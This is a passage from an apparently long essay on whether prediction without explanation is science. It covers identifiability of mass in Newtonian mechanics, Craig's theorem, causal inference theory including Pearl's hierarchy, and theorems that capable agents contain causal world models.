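A harder problem is that interventions come from outside the system. Pearl accepts that a model of the entire universe leaves nothing outside to intervene, so causes disappear. Russell may therefore be right about a complete physics of the universe, while Woodward is right about any part of the world that people can treat as separate from the rest. Ross and Spurrett take a similar position in *Notions of cause* (2007), where they defend an approximation to Russell's conclusion and try to explain why scientists still talk about causes.

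For Woodward, a perfect predictor of photographs has a causal model only if someone can change something in it that corresponds to Jupiter's mass and get the right new orbit. Its accuracy on the actual sky does not show whether this is possible.

### Whether motions determine mass

Mach had defined mass from motions, and in the 1950s logicians asked whether any such definition could succeed. In 1953, J. C. C. McKinsey, A. C. Sugar and Patrick Suppes published axioms for classical mechanics in which a system consists of particles, times, positions, masses and forces, and each particle's mass times its acceleration equals the sum of the forces on it. *Philosophy and the Axiomatic Foundations of Physics* (McKinsey and Suppes, 1953) uses essentially the same axioms.

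The Italian logician Alessandro Padoa had devised a test for whether axioms define a term by means of other terms. If two systems satisfy the axioms and agree on the other terms but differ on the one in question, the axioms do not define it. Doubling every mass and every force in a system changes the masses but leaves every particle's position at each time the same, so positions and times do not define mass. In 1954, Suppes wrote that the same holds in nearly any reasonable set of axioms for mechanics.

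Doubling everything leaves the ratios of the masses unchanged, and Mach had claimed to define only the ratios. Van Fraassen retells a further case from Suppes in which even the ratios are undetermined. A body moves at constant velocity for as long as it exists. Its acceleration is zero, so the total force on it is zero, whether it is made of cork or lead.

The economist Herbert Simon, who had published his own axioms for mechanics in 1947, replied that such cases are exceptional. Consider three bodies that act only on one another, with accelerations in a plane of (3, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1.5). Newton's third law implies that the masses times the accelerations add up to zero:

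m₁(3, 0) + m₂(−1, 1) + m₃(0, −1.5) = (0, 0).

The first components give m₂ = 3m₁ and the second give m₂ = 1.5m₃, so the masses are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2. A single moment of the motion is enough to determine them up to a common scale.

Suppose two double stars exert no force on each other. Within each pair, the accelerations give the ratio of the two masses. But a physicist can double the values assumed for both masses in one pair, along with the forces between them, and still predict the same motions. The laws of motion alone therefore do not determine how the masses in one pair compare with those in the other. Adding the law of gravitation makes the comparison identifiable from the same observations, because it also specifies how strong the forces are. If the two pairs have the same separation, and one pair circles in one year and the other in two, the faster pair has four times the total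 mass.

Simon defined a measure, which is a way of assigning sizes to sets, on the possible systems of Newtonian particles. He proved that mass is definable "almost everywhere", meaning that the exceptions form a set of size zero, as a single point does on a dartboard. Van Fraassen objects that there are still infinitely many exceptions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to eliminate mass from the basic vocabulary of physics.

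Simon had met the same issue in economics. A record of the prices and quantities in a market does not by itself give the demand curve, because each sale reflects supply as well as demand. Economists and statisticians ask whether a hidden quantity is identifiable, and they accept exceptional values at which it is not. Simon's *Models of Discovery and Other Topics in the Methods of Science* (1977) applies this idea to the theoretical terms of science. On this view, mass is an unknown that observers can usually calculate from the motions using the theory. Causal inference researchers now ask whether causes are identifiable.

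Whether an observer can intervene also affects the answer. In the late 1930s, C. G. Pendse asked whether someone who only watches an isolated system can work out the masses in it. According to Dale, Pendse found that, in general, no finite number of observations determines the masses uniquely if there are eight or more bodies. But van Fraassen summarises the same series of papers as showing that the motions determine the masses in almost all cases. Dale also notes that Pendse's observer cannot intervene. If the observer can isolate any two bodies and let them act on each other, Mach's definition yields every mass ratio.

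A program that predicts photographs of the sky is in the same position as Pendse's observer. Where the motions and the laws together determine a body's mass, the photographs contain the information needed to find it. If a body neither accelerates nor visibly disturbs anything else, no program can find its mass, but its mass will also never affect a photograph.

### Craig's theorem and the theoretician's dilemma

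Scientists might be able to do without a term they cannot define. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued this about inner states. If a stimulus determines an inner state, and that state determines the response, then a psychologist can study how the response depends on the stimulus and ignore the inner state.

Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, turned the argument into a general puzzle, in which science does not need terms such as "mass" and "electron" whether or not they connect observations. If they do not, they are useless. If they do, a law that connects the observations directly could take their place.

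The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that any fully formalised theory, meaning one with rules so explicit that a machine could check every proof, can be replaced by a theory that has the same observable consequences but contains no theoretical words. In his method, a machine lists every statement that follows from the original theory and strikes out those that contain a theoretical word. This leaves all the theory's observable consequences, but the list is endless, and Craig needed axioms that a machine could recognise. One way to get them is to write the nth statement on the list n times, joined by "and". To check a candidate axiom, the machine counts the copies, runs the list as far as that number and checks whether the statement there matches.

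For Newton's theory, the new axioms would be statements such as "If the dots are here on Monday and there on Tuesday, they will be in this third place on Friday." None of these infinitely many axioms would mention mass, but together they would imply everything about the dots that Newton's theory implies.

Hempel accepted Craig's theorem but denied that a theory's only purpose is to connect observations by strict deduction. One of his reasons was economy, since Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms. Craig himself wrote that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". The method also needs the original theory to start from, so nobody could have used it to predict the motions of the planets before Newton.

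Another reason was that scientists use theories to make inferences that are probable, not certain. Hempel's example is a theory in which white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. In the theory, it also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in warmer air. A chemist finds a substance with all five symptoms, concludes that it is probably white phosphorus, and predicts that it will catch fire in air warmer than 30°C.

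This prediction does not follow by deduction. Each symptom also occurs in other substances, and the theory does not include the claim that anything with all five must be phosphorus. The only statements about observables that follow from the theory are truths of logic. Craig's method therefore returns an empty theory, and the chemist who relied on it could not predict the fire.

Hempel also thought that terms for hidden quantities help scientists extend a theory. If "temperature" means the reading on a mercury thermometer, it has no meaning below the freezing point of mercury. But if it refers to a hidden quantity that mercury indicates, physicists can add other thermometers and keep the same laws.

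Philosophers have disputed parts of this answer. The thesis *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects the argument that Craig's replacement loses inductive power, but argues that the replacement can lose explanatory power under each of ten prominent accounts of explanation. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* records that by 1969 Hempel himself considered the picture of theories behind his essay "misleading in several respects".

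Craig's theorem implies that a perfect predictor of the sky could in principle contain nothing but statements about dots. A real program cannot store an infinite list, so it must generate its predictions from something more compact. Hempel's argument from economy gives some reason to expect a quantity like mass inside a very good predictor, though other compact methods might do as well.

### Van Fraassen on being right about observables

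Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) defends a more moderate position than Pearson's. He keeps hidden variables in physics without redefining them, and when physicists write about mass, he takes them to mean a real property of bodies. But he holds that science aims only to find "empirically adequate" theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things and events are all true. A scientist can accept Newton's theory and use it every day while remaining undecided about whether mass exists.

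In the axioms of McKinsey, Sugar and Suppes, every body has a mass. In Simon's, a body that never accelerates has no defined mass, and a system by the mathematician George Mackey arbitrarily gives all such bodies the same mass. All three fit exactly the same observations, so van Fraassen treats them as equally good. He calls empirical adequacy "the basic criterion of success in science".

For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a why-question that particular people ask for their own purposes. The ability to explain is a practical benefit of a theory and gives no extra reason to believe it. He can therefore grant that explanations need causes or hidden variables and still reject premise 4, that prediction without explanation is not science. A perfect predictor of the sky would achieve the aim of science for the sky, but it could not replace Newton's theory, which also has to be right about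 pendulums, tides and lead balls.

A thought experiment in Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) shows why that aim matters. Poincaré imagines a solar system in which every planet happens to move in a perfect circle, all in the same plane, with masses too small to disturb one another noticeably. Astronomers there conclude that planets can move only in circles and that a planet's position alone determines its velocity. Their predictions are perfect until a very massive body from distant space passes through and disturbs all the orbits. The astronomers expect the circles to return afterward, but the planets settle into ellipses, and the astronomers have to rebuild their mechanics.

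If the massive body never comes, the rule of circles correctly describes every motion the planets ever make. It therefore meets van Fraassen's standard as far as the sky is concerned, but it wrongly predicts what would happen if something disturbed the planets. Chomsky and colleagues require an explanation to get that counterfactual right. Van Fraassen's defenders can reply that no observation of the sky in such a world would reveal the error.

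### Deutsch's oracle

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch argues against treating prediction as the purpose of science. He imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but provides no explanations. If prediction were the purpose of science, this oracle would leave us with no further use for theories.

Deutsch asks how we would use the oracle to build a spaceship. We could describe a design, and the oracle would predict that the ship will explode on take-off, but it would not explain why or how to change the design. To improve it, we would need some understanding of what makes spaceships explode. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the outcome of any experiment we carry out, and nobody thinks this makes theories unnecessary.

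The example is less decisive if the oracle is fast and easy to consult. Engineers could submit a million variations of the spaceship and keep one that does not explode, without knowing why it works. They would still have to choose which variations to try, and a blind search might never find one that flies among the enormous number of possible designs. How far search can replace understanding depends on the problem.

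Deutsch's oracle also answers questions about interventions, because an experiment is an intervention. Someone could ask it how fast two lead balls will accelerate towards each other, or what a moon would do beside a planet four times as heavy, and use the answers to work out Newton's laws. By Woodward's standard, those answers contain all the causal information anyone could ask for, but Deutsch still denies that they are an explanation. A program that only predicts the next photograph of the sky provides much less, because it can do that perfectly without giving any answer about a planet that engineers have moved or made heavier.

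## What observation alone can establish about causes, 1921 to 2026

In 1921, ten years after Pearson argued that correlation should replace causation, the American geneticist Sewall Wright published a method for calculating with both. He wanted to know what determines the birth weight of guinea pigs. In his records, each extra day in the womb went with an extra 5.66 grams at birth. But pups in large litters grow more slowly and arrive sooner, so part of that figure reflects the size of the litter. Wright drew a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a number. The correlation between two variables is then a sum over the routes that connect them, and each route contributes the product of the numbers along it. He solved the resulting equations and found that the extra day itself adds only 3.34 grams.

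Wright's method, path analysis, takes the causal arrows from biology and uses the data only to estimate their strengths. In 1934 he called deducing causes from correlations alone an "impossible task". Premise 2 of the case against machine learning, that correlations do not determine causes or hidden variables, is a general form of the same claim. Mathematicians have since proved a version of it and worked out which extra assumptions make the deduction possible.

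In a book published in 1956, after his death, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a partial method for inferring causes from correlations. He argued that if two kinds of event occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or they share a common cause. For example, if two actors in a touring company keep falling ill on the same days, they have probably eaten the same food. Once we know whether the shared meal was bad, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's.

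Reichenbach's principle leaves open which explanation is right, and it has apparent exceptions. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain both rose for centuries, so they are correlated although nothing connects them. Lange and Kording object in *Causality in the human niche* (2025) that people have no use for treating every relation as causal. Their example is the relation between the concept of a bicycle and the property of having wheels.

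### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl and others later turned diagrams like Wright's into a general theory. Its central object is the structural causal model, which Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, describes as a generalisation of the equations that economists and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

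- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables of interest;
- a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from background variables and other variables of interest;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

To represent an intervention on a variable, we replace its function with a constant and leave the other functions unchanged. Such a model answers three kinds of question, which Shpitser and Pearl (2008) had already arranged in a hierarchy in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*. Questions about seeing concern what one observation implies about another. Questions about doing concern what would follow an intervention. Questions about imagining are counterfactual and concern what would have happened in a case that in fact went differently.

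An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the three answers can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills everyone else who takes it. Doctors give it mostly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of the rest, so the drug looks excellent. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 per cent would. Of the patients who died without the drug, only about 2 per cent would have lived if they had taken it.

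### Two models with the same data

A smaller example shows why no amount of observation settles such questions by itself. Let X and Y be two lights, each on (1) or off (0).

In model A, a fair coin sets X. Y copies X nine times in ten and otherwise takes the opposite value.

In model B, a fair coin U, which nobody can see, sets X. Y copies U nine times in ten and otherwise takes the opposite value. X has no influence on Y.

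In both models, both lights are on 45 per cent of the time, both are off 45 per cent of the time, and each light is on alone 5 per cent of the time. Suppose somebody switches X on by hand. In model A, Y still copies X, so Y is on with probability 0.9. In model B, switching X on doesn't affect the hidden coin U. Half the time U is 1 and Y is on with probability 0.9, and half the time U is 0 and Y is on with probability 0.1, so the overall probability that Y is on is 0.5.

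| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A network that learns to predict Y from X achieves its lowest possible loss, an average of 0.47 bits per prediction, by assigning a probability of 0.9 to the matching value. This minimum is the same in both models, so minimizing the loss does not favor representing one model over the other, and a billion more observations would only confirm the same four percentages.

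The observations do narrow the answer somewhat. X is already on in half of all cases, and switching it on by hand would change nothing in those, so Y would be on in at least 45 per cent of all cases. In the other half, Y might always be on after X is switched on, or never. The probability of Y after someone switches X on must therefore lie between 0.45 and 0.95, whatever the true model is.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, uses this kind of example against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they and their training data grow. Thomas argues that different causal structures can produce the same observations, so networks could all converge on the same representation and still be unable to predict the effects of interventions.

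Similarly, an experiment can show how a treatment changes the recovery rate without showing what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a model that we can read as a drug trial. Half the patients survive only if they take the drug, and the other half survive only if they do not. In a randomised trial, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive, exactly as they might if the drug did nothing. Yet in this model a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it, whereas if the drug did nothing, that patient would have died anyway.

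### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. In their terms, one level of the hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that agrees with the true one at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. Complete knowledge of the lower level would then answer every question at the higher level. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, this almost never happens.

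"Almost never" here means that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero, like the exceptions in Simon's theorem about mass. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have exactly zero probability of being in that set.

There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing, which matters most to premise 2. Given any model in which some variables depend on others, Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival in which a single hidden variable drives everything, as U does in model B. The rival produces the same observations, but no intervention on one observed variable affects another. If the variables in the true model do not depend on one another, a dependence can be added without changing the observations. The only exceptions concern the step from doing to imagining. For example, if experiments show that Y always copies X, they also establish what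 Y would have been in any particular case if X had been different.

Ibeling and Icard, who also worked on the original theorem, proved a version of it about statistical testing. No statistical test can verify any assumption strong enough to let researchers infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general, even if the researchers know the order in which the variables take their values.

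The theorem applies to neural networks too, even though a large enough network can approximate practically any function. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) defined a neural causal model, in which a separate neural network replaces each function in a structural causal model. They proved that for any structural causal model with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it exactly at all three levels. A network can therefore contain the right causal model. But they also proved that, for almost every true model, a neural causal model can fit the observations perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions. In the two-lights example, networks can express both A and B, and training on the lights does not select between them.

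Xia and colleagues then add a causal diagram as an inductive bias, which excludes networks that conflict with it. Their algorithm tests whether the diagram and the data together determine an effect by training two networks to fit the data, one while maximizing the effect and the other while minimizing it. If both networks give the same effect, the effect is identifiable. If the diagram for the two lights allows a hidden common cause, the networks will give different effects.

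Premise 2 is therefore correct about correlations without added assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result, because much of the field's work is finding modest assumptions that let observations support causal conclusions. Whether a learning program can infer causes from correlations thus depends on what its designers, training data or inductive bias add.

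### How observations can reveal direction

In *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an invented survey to show how this can work. People report whether they are overweight, whether they exercise and whether they use a certain website. Among those who exercise, 10 per cent are overweight, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. Website users also exercise less, but about 14 per cent of both overweight people and everyone else use the website.

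In the survey, weight and internet use are not correlated. If exercise kept people slim and also kept them off the internet, slim people would use the website less. Weight and internet use would also be correlated if exercise were a link in a causal chain between them. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* therefore concludes that both affect exercise and that exercise affects neither. A variable that two others affect in this way is called a collider, and holding it fixed makes its causes correlated. Among the people in the survey who exercise, 6 per cent of website users are overweight, compared with 11 per cent of non-users. The paper reaches its conclusion without an experiment or any record of what came first.

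The argument requires at least three variables. With only two, such as earthquakes and recessions, either one might cause the other, or something hidden might cause both, and every table of frequencies fits all three explanations. The argument also requires an assumption called faithfulness, which says that effects do not exactly cancel. A good thermostat violates this assumption by turning up the heating just enough to offset the cold outside. The heating strongly affects the indoor temperature, but someone who only reads the meters sees no correlation between the two. Exact violations have measure zero, but near-violations are common, and in a finite sample they are just as misleading.

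Assuming faithfulness can even let us distinguish model A from model B. Suppose we can observe occasional power cuts that switch X off. Y goes off more often during the cuts in model A, because it copies X, but not in model B. If the cuts make no difference to Y, we can conclude that X does not influence Y. If a separate fault affects Y but not X, then Y does not influence X either, so their correlation must come from a hidden common cause. The hierarchy theorem still holds, because a model in which one hidden variable drives the lights, the power cuts and the faults could produce the same observations. But the influences in that model would have to cancel exactly, which faithfulness rules out.

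The shape of the random variation in the data can also reveal which variable is the cause. Suppose X is the roll of one die, and Y is X plus the roll of another. If we predict Y from X with a straight line, the error depends only on the other die, so it is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best straight-line guess is half of Y, and the error is half the difference between the dice. This error is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. When Y is 12, both dice must show six and the error is zero, but when Y is 7, the error can be as large as 2.5 in either direction. The error is independent of the predictor only when we predict the effect from the cause, so a statistician could tell that X causes Y. If the variation were Gaussian (a bell curve), the errors would be independent both ways, and the statistician could not use them to tell the direction. Ibeling and Icard cite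 the general result that observations are enough to identify every model with linear functions, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes.

Time order is a simpler clue. If X always comes before Y, then Y does not cause X. However, a barometer falls before a storm without causing it, and model B would also fit the data if its hidden coin set X a second before Y.

Data from several environments can reveal more about causes. Suppose that in another town, the switch for X is faulty and gives the wrong value one time in five. In model A, Y copies X, so Y is still on 90 per cent of the time when X is on. In model B, X now matches the hidden coin only 80 per cent of the time, and the figure for Y falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. An observer who compares the towns can tell the models apart without touching either light, provided that the fault changes only how X gets its value.

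### Recovering hidden variables

So far, the task has been to find arrows between mostly visible variables. Recovering a hidden variable, such as mass, is harder. In a standard example, two people talk at once in a room while two microphones record them. Each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, with unknown weights. Independent component analysis looks for a way to unmix the recordings so that the results are statistically independent. This recovers the voices, except for their order and loudness, if they are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. The method works because wrongly unmixed voices, like the sum and difference of the dice, can be uncorrelated but still depend on each other.

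The brightness of a pixel depends on the planets' positions in a complicated, nonlinear way, not as a simple sum. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence is not enough to recover the sources if the mixing can be any nonlinear function, because one can always construct independent components that are still mixtures. Given two microphone recordings of two voices, for example, one can replace each value in the first recording with its percentile rank, and each value in the second with its percentile rank among only those moments when the first recording originally had the same value. The two new sequences are independent, but the first is still a recording of both voices, on a stretched scale. A network trained only to find independent factors could produce these sequences instead of the separate voices.

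Starting in 2016, Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that extra structure can make the solution unique again. One of their conditions is that some observed quantity, such as time, changes how the hidden sources vary while the mixing stays the same. For example, each speaker might be loud in some minutes and quiet in others. The percentile trick would then need a single formula that gives independent results in every minute. No false solution can do that if the changes are varied enough. The method then recovers the true sources, but not their order or original scales. A program that found mass this way might represent its logarithm.

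### Causal discovery with hidden common causes

Some methods try only to detect a hidden common cause, not to reconstruct it. A long-established one, Fast Causal Inference, tests which observed variables are independent of one another and under which conditions. It returns a diagram that marks where the evidence doesn't settle an arrow's direction and where there may be a hidden cause. In *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) warn that an error in one independence test can spread through the rest of the diagram. They describe a newer variant that scores many candidate diagrams against the data and returns a ranked list.

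They also simulate a drug that lowers blood pressure and fit models of its effect using several sets of input variables. The best-fitting set includes a collider, a variable affected by hidden causes of the dose and hidden causes of the blood pressure. The model with that set predicts that a higher dose will raise blood pressure, although it lowers it. Choosing a model by fit alone would therefore mislead a doctor here about the drug's effect on blood pressure.

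In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on artificial datasets generated by known causal models. Given a new table of observations, it outputs the probability that each variable causes each of the others, and a separate probability that each pair shares a hidden cause. On 14 real and partly simulated datasets, it averaged 0.875 errors per variable in drawing the arrows from cause to effect, compared with 0.956 for the best of 18 other methods.

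The hierarchy theorem still applies to FoundCause. Blöbaum and colleagues note that the training data act as prior assumptions about which causal models are likely. Given only the two lights, FoundCause's output could reflect no more than which kind of model was more common in its training. Still, a network trained entirely by prediction learned to use asymmetries like the one in the dice example, so learning from examples is compatible with inferring causes.

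### What the solar system makes easy

Astronomers worked out Jupiter's mass from the motion of points of light. The hierarchy theorem allows this because they also relied on assumptions. The sky's equivalent of model B is a planetarium in which one hidden machine drives every light, so pushing Jupiter's light aside would not affect the lights for its moons. Photographs of the real sky can't strictly rule out such a machine on their own. Several useful assumptions that do rule it out are true, or very nearly true, of the solar system.

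The solar system is almost isolated. The nearest stars pull on the Earth with less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's force, so a strong hidden common cause outside the system is unlikely. Hidden bodies inside it, such as Neptune before 1846, have effects that astronomers can investigate. There is hardly any friction or noise, and the masses barely change. As Russell noted, the state at one moment determines the next. Every body pulls on every other, which would put loops in a causal diagram, but treating each position at each moment as a separate variable removes them.

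Astronomers can also observe the same law in several environments, because it governs planets at different distances, separate families of moons, and comets on steep orbits. Jupiter's effect on a passing comet is close to an experiment, although nobody has to carry it out. Lexell's comet passed close to the Earth in 1770, and in 1779 it came so near Jupiter that its orbit changed completely and nobody has seen it since.

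A planet's mass cancels out of its own path, which violates the important assumption of faithfulness, that causal influences do not cancel out. A method that relied on faithfulness and used only data on small planets circling the Sun would lead us to conclude that a planet's mass has no effect on anything. Astronomers avoided this mistake by observing how planets affect their moons and neighbours.

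They also knew the form of the law, which Newton had reached partly through experiments on Earth. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics as a field in which scientists may recover the mechanisms and can then calculate the answer to any causal question. But they consider recovering a complete causal model essentially hopeless in many practical settings.

### What a successful agent must have learned

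The results so far concern what a learner could infer from data. Richens and Everitt (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind, reasoned instead from what an agent can do to what it must have learned. An agent here is anything that chooses among options in pursuit of a goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proved that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and an exact one if its decisions are perfect.

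The two lights show how the proof works. An agent bets on whether Y will be on or off. We tell it that we will switch X on by hand and then, with some probability, also switch Y off. As we raise that probability, a perfect agent in model A bets on "on" until the probability passes 4/9, where Y's chance of being on is 5/9 × 0.9, or one half. In model B, Y is on only half the time even if we leave it alone, so the agent never prefers "on". We can therefore tell how X affects Y from the probability at which the agent changes its bet. By combining many such tests, Richens and Everitt can work out the whole diagram and its probabilities, including relations between variables the agent never sees.

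The theorem has several conditions:

- the variables have finitely many possible values;
- the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as is the case for pure prediction;
- the best decision depends on how the environment behaves;
- the agent copes with separate changes to every relevant variable, and we tell it which change has occurred.

The result does not cover a measure-zero set of finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt expect it to hold for agents whose actions affect their environment too, but they did not prove this.

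The theorem does not make causal learning easier. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent still cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. An agent that has only watched the two lights cannot reliably bet well once people start touching the switches. A program that passed all these tests, however its engineers had trained it, would refute premise 1, the claim that machine learning only finds correlations. Predicting well under unchanged conditions would not be enough to refute it.

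In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. Here, the model consists of the probabilities that each action, taken in each state, leads to each other state. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it, and we ask the robot to make 50 pushes. It succeeds if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first raises its right arm and the door then opens more than k times. A capable robot picks whichever outcome is more likely, so as we increase k, it switches from the right arm to the left near k = 35. Dividing that number by 50 gives about 0.7, so we can infer the probability from the robot's choices.

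For an agent that handles goals with up to n steps and succeeds at least a fraction 1 − δ as often as the best possible agent, the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error bound is about 0.065. For an agent that succeeds only half as often, it is about 0.092. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees all of them, that the environment's rules never change and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

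Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, if they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

Agents that cope with changed conditions and agents that pursue varied goals contain a model only in the sense that an outsider could reconstruct it from their choices. The theorems about them do not establish that they consult the model when they plan. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model, because they can pick the best action without revealing how likely it is to succeed. Coping with changed conditions takes more causal knowledge than reaching varied goals under constant conditions, because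 it also requires knowing the direction of causation between two things that change at the same moment.

### The Armchairians

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in a blog post, *A causality post, for no particular reason*, whether a mind that never acts would need the idea of cause. He imagined the Armchairians, intelligent beings who never do experiments or build anything, and whose only aim is to predict what will happen next. They are in the same position as a network trained on photographs of the sky.

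Among the readers who replied, the mathematician Timothy Gowers thought that accurate prediction requires explanations, which take the form "A happened because B happened". The statistician Radford Neal argued that the Armchairians would notice that grass grows better after rain, an emptied bucket or a hosing, and that "water makes grass grow" accounts for this better than a separate correlation for each. But Neal added that if they could see every particle, they would find laws that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and might have no use for causes. Russell had made the same point about gravity. Another reader thought that cosmic cycles might be enough to explain the stars and planets.

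The theorem of Richens and Everitt covers pure prediction, which suggests that even beings that never act need causality when conditions change, regardless of who changes them. Lange and Kording instead regard causality as fundamentally a matter of agency, in which case such beings would have little need for it. Suppose the Armchairians watch the two lights in a world where model B is true, but predict as if it were model A. Their predictions are perfect as long as nothing interferes. Then a cat starts walking on the switch for X. On those occasions they still give a probability of 0.9 to the value that matches X, when the true probability is 0.5, and their average loss is 1.74 bits when it could be 1. To do better, they have to distinguish occasions when the cat set X from occasions when X came on in the usual way, which is the distinction between doing and seeing.

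The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought that the Armchairians could eventually learn everything we can by waiting for each experiment to happen by itself, though they might need exponentially longer. Two lead balls are unlikely to end up hanging beside each other on a fine wire by chance, for example, so Armchairian astronomers might never determine the gravitational constant G separately from the planets' masses. This would not affect their predictions as long as they watched only the sky.

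## The dispute over prediction and explanation, 2001 to 2026

Many people who work with data never ask what an intervention would do. A phone company that wants to know which customers are about to leave, for example, needs only a formula that picks them out correctly. In 2001, the American statistician Leo Breiman urged other statisticians to take this attitude more seriously. Chomsky attacked the same attitude in machine learning more than a decade before ChatGPT.

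### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, reports Breiman's estimate that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to a "data modeling" culture. These statisticians guess that a fairly simple formula, such as a straight line plus random noise, describes what is in the box, and they use data to estimate the numbers in the formula. The other 2 per cent, along with many researchers in biology and artificial intelligence, use whatever procedure predicts the outputs best, without expecting its form to resemble anything inside the box.

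Breiman mainly objected that most statisticians draw conclusions about their model and present them as conclusions about nature. In one of his examples, a formula predicts an outcome from five of 30 possible variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and several choices may fit almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. He proposed judging a model by its accuracy on data not used to fit it.

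Pearl also starts from the fact that different models can fit the same data. But whereas Breiman gave up the search for a unique true model, Pearl concludes that researchers must add causal assumptions to choose between the models. The statistician David Cox, in a comment printed with Breiman's paper, pointed out that important predictions often concern changed conditions. He asked, for example, how an intervention that cut doctors' use of X-rays by a tenth would affect cancer rates in the United States. Testing a formula on held-back data from the same hospitals will show whether it has merely memorised its examples, but not whether it has cause and effect the wrong way round.

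### Falling leaves

In a lecture to linguists on 4 October 2010, Chomsky said that physicists look for the laws of motion by doing experiments, many of them thought experiments, that strip away the complications of nature. He said they do not do it by "taking video tapes of leaves falling" and analysing them statistically. *Straw men and Bee Science*, a 2011 Language Log post by the linguist Mark Liberman, transcribes the passage and replies to it.

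Chomsky's example of falling leaves is well chosen, because air resistance brings a leaf to a roughly steady speed within a fraction of a second. Of two leaves with the same shape and size, one that is twice as heavy falls about 1.4 times as fast. Someone who analysed a million videos of falling leaves might well conclude, with Aristotle, that heavier things fall faster. But the difficulty comes from the air resistance on leaves rather than from statistics. Planets move almost without friction, and one of Liberman's readers offered as a counterexample Kepler, who found his laws in Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' natural motion.

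Liberman separates two arguments that Chomsky combines. One is that science should aim for explanation instead of prediction, and the other is that it should rely on contrived experiments instead of natural observation. Liberman largely accepts the first. He disputes the second with the example of Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees. A distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory experiments that bees are colour-blind, but von Frisch doubted the experiments because he had watched bees respond to bright flowers in the field.

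Chomsky developed the argument about goals in the interview *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012). He imagines someone abolishing the physics department and feeding endless videos of the view from a window into the largest available computer. He grants that this would predict what happens next outside the window far better than physicists ever could. But he argues that it would count as success only if success means approximating "a mass of chaotic unanalyzed data", and that it would not give the understanding scientists have sought since Galileo. The phrase "even when successful" in the 2023 essay is the same concession.

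Another example in the interview weakens Chomsky's argument. He recalls that until his childhood, people regarded chemistry as a mere calculating device because nobody could reduce it to physics, and they regarded Niels Bohr's model of the atom the same way. He thinks this dismissal was a mistake, since the older physics was wrong and quantum physics later accommodated chemistry almost unchanged. By his own account, a successful way of calculating experimental results can count as science before anyone can explain why it works. But chemists did have hidden variables, such as atoms and valences, so the example does not cover a predictor that has none.

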